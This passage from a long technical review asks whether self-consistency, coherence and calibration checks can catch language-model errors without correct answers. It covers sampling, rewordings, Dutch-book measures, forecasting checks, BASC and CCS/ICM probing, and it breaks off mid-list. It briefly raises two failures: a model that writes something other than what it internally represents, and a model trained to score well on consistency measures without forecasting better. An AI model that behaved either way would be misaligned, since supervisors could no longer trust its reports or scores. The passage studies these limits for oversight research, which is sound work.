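Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero. Its scores can even fall below 0.5, since correct answers sometimes vary and then look less trustworthy than the repeated errors. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because a model could in principle repeat a wrong answer while giving it a low probability or judging it false when asked. Models do give repeated errors a low probability or judge them false to some extent, but much less than they do for errors that vary.

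Pawar and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at questions where all the samples fell in one group. On six of their seven benchmarks, the model's word probabilities showed more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, looked more certain than the typical right answer.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. It did best in Tan and colleagues' comparison, but it isn't a consistency check, because it learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. On a question set it hadn't trained on, its scores for self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

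Adding a second model helped in almost every case. The second model reads the first one's answer, and another probe examines the second model's activity. Tan and colleagues tried this because the two models seldom made the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Other pairs of models may share more of their errors, as discussed in the comparison of several models below.

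Models that read images show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, uploaded eye-test charts to four consumer chatbots. Each chart contained 61 letter Es, and the chatbot had to say which way each one pointed. On four of the charts all the Es pointed the same way, so a consistent chatbot should give the same label 61 times.

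Grok's fast setting was consistent in 98% of trials, but only 64.1% of its readings over all the charts were correct. Gemini's fast setting was 96% consistent and 43.0% accurate, while GPT's was 100% consistent and 97.0% accurate. The most and least accurate models differed by only four percentage points in consistency, so the consistency score is no use for choosing among them. Claude's fast setting was also fully consistent, but it misread every letter on the chart where all the Es pointed up, mostly as pointing down.

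This study measured consistency within a single reply. That is a weaker test than drawing fresh samples, because a chatbot could pick one direction and repeat it throughout the chart. The errors were still far from random, since the most common direction accounted for 53% to 80% of them for each chatbot and setting.

### What rewordings and translations add

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Repeating the question in the same words may well get the same answer, but rewording it can bring out what they know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to introduce a test for language models. They take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and temperatures, without adding hints, to see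 whether any version gets the right answer.

They tried this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia and other short factual questions. When they used ten rewordings, at least one version produced the right answer for 62% of the errors. No version did for 36%, and for the remaining 2% the model never gave the right answer but sometimes expressed doubt. (Kim and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for the 36%. In the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, it means errors that change from one sample to the next, although Yarin Gal is an author of both.)

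A supervisor could notice the errors in the 62% without an answer key, because the model's wrong answer conflicts with its right one. They could also notice some of the 36%, since a model can move from one wrong answer to another. But the conflict doesn't show which answer is right. For a typical error in the 62%, the right answer appeared in only about 17% of the rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote would usually have picked a wrong answer.

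When one version of the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that it never corrected or doubted fell from 36% to 4%. The model asserted these remaining errors under every condition, and detectors that rely on uncertainty missed half of them.

The share of errors that persist after rewording depends heavily on the subject. Ganesh and colleagues compared TruthfulQA with a set of medical questions on which many models scored about as badly. They shuffled the answer options in the medical questions and the worked examples before each TruthfulQA question. Most of the TruthfulQA errors stayed the same, as one would expect of widespread misconceptions, while the medical errors tended to change from one prompt to the next, as though the models were guessing.

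Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered. On the medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, whatever the order of the options. But Llama 2 changed its answer to about 61% of the questions depending on the order, and Llama 3 to only 31%. Llama 3 is no more accurate, but it may look more dependable to someone who doesn't have the correct answers, and more of its mistakes would pass a check for consistency across orderings.

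Asking a question in several languages can produce correct answers that repeated sampling in one language misses. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this on general facts in 13 languages, having a model translate each question into another language, answer it there, and translate the answer back. At least one answer was right for 86.9% of the questions with one attempt in each of the 13 languages, compared with 76.3% with 13 attempts in the original language. A model may recall a fact about Japan more easily in Japanese, so its answers in English could all repeat a mistake that its answer in Japanese would contradict.

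Diskind and colleagues admit that part of the 86.9% may be luck, since more varied guesses are more likely to include the right one. The correct answer was again often present without being the most common, so a majority vote over the 13 languages was right for about 72% of the questions. For facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested, a selection method that also considered minority answers did slightly better than the vote.

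Some errors persist when a prompt is reworded but disappear when something else about the test changes. Wasif and colleagues tested eye charts with two prompts, one of which explained how to work out the direction of an E. Grok's fast setting gave the same reading under both prompts on only 42% of the charts with a single direction, so rewording would have shown that it was unreliable. Claude's readings never changed, including its wrong reading of the upward chart. In the results from the API, however, Claude read that chart perfectly. The researchers didn't always record the model version, so a difference in versions may explain part of the discrepancy.

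Even so, a supervisor can't be sure of having tried the variation that would correct a given error. Kim and colleagues note that trying more variations can only reduce the number of errors that none of them corrects, so their 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that the model couldn't correct under any wording. Correcting the remaining errors requires something from outside the model. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about a fifth of those they flagged, while most other methods corrected almost none.

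Outside information can also expose a hidden error without correcting it. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Accuracy improved, and many errors that had stayed the same across rewordings of a question began to vary, because different wordings retrieved different passages.

Disagreement between samples, wordings or languages is therefore a good reason to look an answer up, but consistent answers still need checking. For example, Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct a medical question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The model kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, however they ordered the options.

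## Calibration: coherent probabilities and correct ones

A supervisor can tolerate wrong answers if the model gives them low confidence, because the supervisor then knows which answers to look up. The stated probabilities themselves are therefore worth checking. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, for instance that the chances of A and not-A add up to 100%. They are calibrated, in the sense of Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if they match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true.

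Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, always giving 90% to yes and 10% to no, and yes is right for 60 of them. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 100%, so the model is coherent, but the answers it gave 90% were right only 60% of the time. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. This model scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% to every answer.

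A model can also be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it contradicts itself on 50 questions by giving 60% to both A and not-A on each. Exactly 50 of those 100 statements are true. If it also gives 60% to 100 other statements, of which 70 are true, then 120 of its 200 statements at 60% are true, exactly as calibration requires.

### Bets that cannot lose

In 1937, Bruno de Finetti connected coherence to betting by treating each stated probability as a price. If an event has a stated probability of p, a bettor can buy or sell a ticket at price p that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the bettor a profit whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, a set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them.

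Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the best Dutch book to measure incoherence. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event Eᵢ and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, negative for a sale. The bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked is

max over b of min over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (1[Eᵢ happens in ω] − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. It gave 40% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%, but they add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one keeps 0.011 whatever the return, because the payouts cancel. The same figure measures how far the forecasts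 are from coherence, since the smallest adjustment that makes them add up is to raise both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lower the wide one by 0.011.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, this calculation checks everything the probability rules require of a given set of forecasts. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, a model that passes it cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers. The forecasts may still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

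Calibration is harder to settle this way, but a coherence check can sometimes refute it. If a model is calibrated at every level of confidence, its average confidence over a set of statements equals the share of them that are true. For a set made up of statements and their negations, that share is always one half. So if a model's probabilities for A and not-A add up to 110% on average, it is overconfident on those statements, and we can show this without an answer key. The model with 50 contradictions fails this test on its first 100 statements and is calibrated overall only because the other 100 happen to compensate. No coherence check can confirm calibration, because pairs that add up to exactly 100% are compatible with any pattern of outcomes.

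Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to 15 recent models, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked about 14 such events, each in a fresh session. The average profit per unit staked ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, presumably because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. Ranking the models by profit and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

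Repeated sampling would have missed most of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five repetitions for 95% of its answers, yet a bettor could make at least 0.1% against it on 48 of the 100 stock-days. The model's forecasts became less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as that their phone battery was at 70%. Some of the seven remarks tested increased the bettor's profit about tenfold.

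Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one message removed nearly all the incoherence, but a model can make 14 probabilities consistent without having any more information about the stock. The way of asking may also help explain why most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains of outcomes that imply each other. Both checks compare outcomes of a single event, which leaves less room for conflict than questions about several linked events.

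### Ten checks on forecasters

Can coherence predict accuracy before anyone knows the outcomes? Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, made the most direct attempt to find out. They wrote ten checks and measured violations by betting, though with a different kind of bookmaker. In their version, a trader who moves the probability of something from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if it turns out to be true. The violation is the largest gain that the trader can guarantee by moving the model's forecasts. For a statement P and its negation, with F for the model's forecasts, it equals

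V = −2 log( √(F(P) · (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) · F(not P)) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057 because the logarithm penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1. This seems right, since the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more to a decision than the difference between 50% and 60%.

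To compare violations with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes that the models couldn't have learned in training. They took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. The forecasters were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models of that time, with and without written reasoning. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of the violation and the Brier score. A high positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

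| Check | Rule for the forecasts | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
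| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) · F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | F(P) · F(Q given P) · F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) · F(Q) + F(P given not Q) · (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

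The conditional check did best, with an impressive correlation of 0.92, the only one above 0.9. The researchers' second measure of violation, based on standard deviations, gave 0.87 for the same check and questions. Negation is the simplest rule, but on the news questions, forecasters that obeyed it more closely tended to be slightly less accurate.

A forecaster can pass some coherence checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. This forecaster fails the conditional check, because P(A) × P(B given A) is 0.25 but the forecaster's answer for P(A and B) is 0.5. They expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That may be true of language models in practice, but a consistent picture can still be inaccurate. A forecaster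 who treats every basic question as an independent fair coin toss, and calculates the answers to compound questions accordingly, passes all ten checks with a Brier score of 0.25 on the basic questions.

### Why the correlation doesn't certify a model

The correlation was measured across fewer than fifteen forecasters, since the researchers left out any that did worse than answering 50% to every question. Even at 0.92, about 15% of the variation in accuracy is unrelated to the violations, so any one forecaster's accuracy may be far from what its violations would predict. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks, but general ability doesn't seem to explain all of it. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

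The Brier score also measures more than calibration. It rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as for stating the right frequencies. So even a perfect correlation with the Brier score wouldn't show that events to which a particular model assigns 80% happen 80% of the time.

The correlation is least trustworthy for a model that someone has deliberately made consistent. Paleka and colleagues built one called ArbitrageForecaster. It collects a base model's forecasts for a question and a related one, such as its negation, and replaces them with the coherent pair that the betting calculation yields. It then returns the new forecast for the original question. They used GPT-4o mini as the base model and applied the procedure up to four times. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds.

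| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule, before and after | Violation of the conditional rule | Average violation, all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
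| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the rule it enforced. The negation repair removed about 90% of the negation violations, but it doubled the violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The expected-evidence repair slightly improved almost all the results, perhaps because it brings other relevant events into the forecast. Overall, the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the rules they hadn't used for repairs. They warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to score well on the consistency measure without forecasting any better.

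The betting calculation guarantees an improvement only in the total score of the forecasts it repairs. Take forecasts of 50% for A and 60% for not-A. The repair changes them to about 45% and 55%, which improves the pair's total logarithmic score by about 0.01 whether or not A happens. If A happens, the forecast for A has become worse, and the forecast for not-A has improved by slightly more. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two forecasts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its output. An improvement of 0.01 is also tiny compared with the error of a forecaster who says 50% but should have said 90%.

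Improving accuracy probably does more for coherence than the reverse. Correct probabilities are coherent, so a model that gets close enough to them on every question must lose most of its incoherence. Andrews cites an experiment that fits this, in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks decreased, although the training didn't target those checks.

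Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. A forecaster that fails them is certainly wrong somewhere. The case for trusting one that passes rests on a link between consistency and accuracy that was found in 2024 models, on questions that resolved within months. Nobody can test whether that link holds for these questions until they resolve.

### Estimating error from disagreement

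Another line of work estimates a system's error rate from its disagreement with itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate, although two classifiers that are each wrong on 34% of the images could in principle disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifiers were wrong on 33.7% of the images and disagreed on 30.7% when only their starting weights differed. When their training images also differed, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

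Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Their theorem also applies to a single model that draws its answers at random, so an example with a language model will do. Suppose it answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time on each of a large set of questions. Two samples disagree if one is A and the other is B, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the model is calibrated, A is right for 80% of these questions. A sample is wrong 20% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, so the error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is again 0.32. For a calibrated model, the correct answer has the same distribution as a sample, so a sample differs from the correct answer as often as two samples differ from each other.

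Without calibration the equality disappears.

| Share of the questions where A is right | Disagreement between two samples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The samples look the same in every row. Someone who reads 0.32 as the error rate has assumed the second row.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular. The disagreement rate is only known to be a good estimate if the model is known to be calibrated on the questions at hand. Checking that takes labels, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem is less remarkable than it looks, because the disagreement rate is the error rate the model would have if the correct answers followed its own probabilities, and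 the kind of calibration that Jiang and colleagues assume means that, on average, they do.

Jiang and colleagues accept the point about labels, which they added to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They argue in defence that calibration seems safe to assume when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Even on new CIFAR-10 images, calibration got worse as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. It was worse still on a set that included images from another source. So the assumption is weakest on unfamiliar inputs and those on which classifiers disagree, where a supervisor would most want an estimate of the error rate.

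The method still works better than this criticism might suggest. Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement even where calibration was poor, which they say the calibration theory doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues found that the error and disagreement rates were close for many pairs of training and test sets in different visual styles. But with classifiers pretrained on a large image collection, the method failed for three pairs, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. A supervisor without labels can't tell whether a new set of questions is one of the exceptions.

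### Calibrated to agreement

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, separate what the samples can guarantee from what they can't. Their method is Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration, or BASC. It gives a language model's answers a confidence score without using any correct answers, and works as follows:

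1. Take a set of questions, have the model answer each one twice, and record whether the two answers match.
2. Give each first answer a rough score, such as the average probability of its words, or a score learned from the model's internal activity and a separate set of matches.
3. Fit a rising step function from the rough score to the share of matches.
4. For a new question, draw a single answer, compute its rough score and report the fitted share as the confidence.

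A match on one question is very weak evidence, since it is a yes or a no. But if the second answers match 75% of the time for questions with a rough score near 0.9, 75% is a fair estimate of that group's agreement rate.

Write C for the reported confidence, S for the probability that another sample would match the answer, and Z for correctness, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

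|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

The left side is the calibration error at confidence C. The term |E[S | C] − C| is the gap between confidence and agreement. We can measure this gap from matches between samples, and Zollo and colleagues prove that its average shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, for any distribution of questions. The term |E[Z − S | C]| is the gap between agreement and correctness. We can't measure it from any number of matches, and Zollo and colleagues state that their method doesn't imply it is small.

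Suppose a model's answers in some group have an agreement rate of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70. Given enough questions, BASC reports 95% confidence for them, so the gap between confidence and agreement is zero, but the hidden gap is 0.25. If the accuracy were 0.95, the hidden gap would be zero, yet the samples, the matches and the reported confidence could all be the same. Like bias in the split of error into bias and variance, the hidden gap does not shrink with further sampling.

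This is the calibration assumption of Jiang and colleagues again. Agreement is 1 minus disagreement and accuracy is 1 minus error, so if the model draws both answers in the same way, average agreement equals average accuracy exactly when disagreement equals error. BASC requires the stronger condition that the equality holds within each group of answers that get the same confidence.

The guaranteed part is weak in practice. The bound is proportional to n^(−1/6) · √(log n), where n is the number of questions used for the fit. For the largest fit, which used 400 questions, that expression is about 0.9, while the error itself can't exceed 1. Shrinking the factor n^(−1/6) tenfold would take a million times as many questions. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose at the sizes they used, so the case for the method rests on their experiments.

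They tested nine open reasoning models on two sets of math problems and six of those models on three sets of factual questions, for a total of 36 pairings of a model with a question set. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the answers are sorted into twelve groups by confidence. As before, AUROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

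| Confidence score | Error, all | Error, mathematics | Error, factual questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| BASC, from word probabilities | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| BASC, from a learned score (two answers per question) | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| Share of 100 further samples that match | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
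| The same two-step method with correct answers | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

BASC cuts the calibration error of word probabilities by about two thirds, a strong result for a method that uses no correct answers. It comes fairly close to the version trained on them.

The row for 100 samples best shows the limit. There, the confidence almost equals the agreement rate, so nearly all of the remaining error is the hidden gap. That error is 0.037 on mathematics, where most of the models were right most of the time, and 0.144 on factual questions. This fits the earlier finding that models often repeat the same misconception when a question depends on recall. BASC has a smaller error on factual questions, probably because its cruder scores group different kinds of answers together, so some overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

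BASC from word probabilities also hardly changes how answers rank by confidence, and its AUROC is no better than that of the word probabilities themselves. It usefully corrects the general level of confidence but gives a supervisor little new help in picking out wrong answers.

The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same source as those used for fitting. When the researchers fitted BASC on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other, the version based on word probabilities had an error of 0.140, which was worse than the 0.101 for the raw word probabilities. The version with a learned score did better, with an error of 0.095. Without correct answers, nobody would have known which version to prefer. A few checked answers would also expose the hidden gap, and the discussion of outside evidence below covers how many are needed.

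### Confidence in the model's own words

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. Stated confidence did badly in the experiments with BASC, but Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and had each model state its confidence along with its answer. They also drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with the three further samples.

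Part of the difference is that three samples can produce only four different scores, while Zollo and colleagues' comparison used 100 samples. They also used small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Stated confidence was among the worst signals in one study and among the best in the other. A supervisor choosing a signal for a new model can't tell from the outputs alone which study's models the new one resembles.

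Agreement between samples also failed to expose some errors, as one would expect when samples share a misconception. DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three further samples repeated the wrong answer. The same happened for two of Sonnet's eight errors. The repeated errors included a wrong boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance. These proportions are rough because there were only 17 errors in total.

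Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent. They kept each answer fixed and asked the model about it again in different ways, once for the probability that it was right and once for the probability that it was wrong. The results should have matched the model's earlier assessment of the same answer, but they differed from it by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If a supervisor had accepted answers above 80% confidence and rejected the rest, the change of prompt alone would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

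Such a shift shows that the confidence is unreliable as a measurement, but it doesn't show that either number is miscalibrated. Two different scores for the same answers can both be calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time is calibrated if it says 90% about every answer, and also if it says 100% about the right ones and 0% about the wrong ones. Only a difference in the averages would prove that at least one score is miscalibrated, because a calibrated score must average to the model's accuracy. When DeepSeek assessed its answers in a separate step, its confidence averaged 78%, against an accuracy of 91%, which took an answer key to measure.

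Meyer and colleagues also had to correct the answer key first. They inspected every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. They dropped one further question, on the origin of French fries, because its answer was disputed. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. Before the correction, a confident right answer like that one counted as evidence of overconfidence.

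## Searching for the truth as the most coherent set of answers

A consistency check can flag answers that may be wrong. Some researchers hope coherence can also identify correct answers, so they search for the set of answers that fits together best and treat it as correct. This is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model's best answers without using correct labels. If this worked reliably, people could train a superhuman system on its own labels without having to grade its work.

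Many sets of answers are equally coherent but only one is correct, so a method that finds the correct one must use something besides consistency.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the worry that a model may write something other than what it knows. A model trained to imitate people can repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters can learn errors that the raters don't notice. They therefore ignore the model's answers and look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on these activations without any labels:

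1. Write out each yes/no question with both answers, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true.
2. Record the model's activations for each text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This normalisation removes the most obvious difference between the two groups, which is their last word.
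4. Train a probe that turns the activations for a text into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 50% to every text would satisfy that condition, so the other term penalizes uncertain answers. It is small only if at least one probability is close to 0.

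Burns and colleagues tried this on ten datasets. CCS was right on 71.2% of the questions, averaged over five language models of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. They also put a series of absurd answers in front of the questions, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 80%. A series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd ones may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers that it internally represented as wrong.

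The loss doesn't determine which answers are true. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.1 to the "No" text. Its loss is 0 + 0.1² = 0.01. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, as it does for any probe whose probabilities add up to 1. So a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate, which requires correct labels, though not many. If a probe is right 71.2% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of eleven labelled questions will pick the right direction with probability 0.93.

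Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, without labels, which side of the probe is true. If statements A and B land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false, and the side it lands on is the false side. The same conjunction check exposed the model that reverses every answer. It works only if the model represents truth the same way for compound statements as for simple ones, and Burns and colleagues propose it only in principle. It also depends on the tester's knowledge of English. Swapping true and false turns every logical rule for "and" into a rule for "or", so a tester who didn't know which word was which still couldn't tell which side was true.

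### Other features that obey the same rules

A complete reversal is only one of the wrong solutions that CCS can't rule out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that there is one for every yes/no property of the questions. (Sebastian Farquhar later led the work on semantic entropy.) Let h be any such property, for instance 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the loss

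[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

which is the best possible score. They also proved that anyone can take a trained probe, choose any subset of the questions and reverse its answers to them without changing the loss. (This uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.) All 2ⁿ patterns of answers to n questions are therefore equally good.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but training may never find them, because the probes in these experiments are simple and can only detect features that the activations represent in a simple way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds, mainly with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, many probes learned to detect that word, some of them perfectly,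 and did no better than chance on the review.

Real data seldom contain anything so odd, so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another test, worked examples showed that Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. The prompt didn't include her answer to the current question, but almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. The researchers admit they don't know whether the probes really track her beliefs. In the film reviews, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether two words in the prompt match.

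Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can also obey the coherence rules. Adding more rules would presumably eliminate some candidates, since few people's beliefs are fully coherent, but it wouldn't eliminate the beliefs of a careful thinker who is wrong.

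Much of the success of CCS that Burns and colleagues attributed to consistency seems to come from the contrast pairs. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn, using five datasets on which CCS works well. The full method scored between 87% and 100%. It still scored between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but only between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions, because the two texts in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true.

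Schouten and Bloem also found a natural case of the Alice problem in COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, such as what happened after a host served dinner. They used a variant of CCS that ranks directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. The top direction tracked whether the answer was pleasant ("His guests were gracious") or unpleasant ("His guests went hungry"), and it matched the correct answer only 53% of the time. The second direction matched it 70% of the time. A user without labels can see from this method that two directions stand out, but Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and compare the directions with the correct labels to learn which one tracked plausibility.

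### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to solve this problem with a more demanding kind of coherence. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts from a set D of unlabelled items, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and gives each item xᵢ a label yᵢ, such as "true" or "false". A good set of labels should make each label easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability:

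P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

The probabilities come from a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict text. To compute each term of the sum, the algorithm shows the model the other items and their labels as worked examples. The score is high if all the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises.

Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. To prevent this, ICM counts logical conflicts, I(D), using simple rules. Two different answers to one problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. The combined score is

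U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of predictability. There are far too many possible labelings to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any conflicts.
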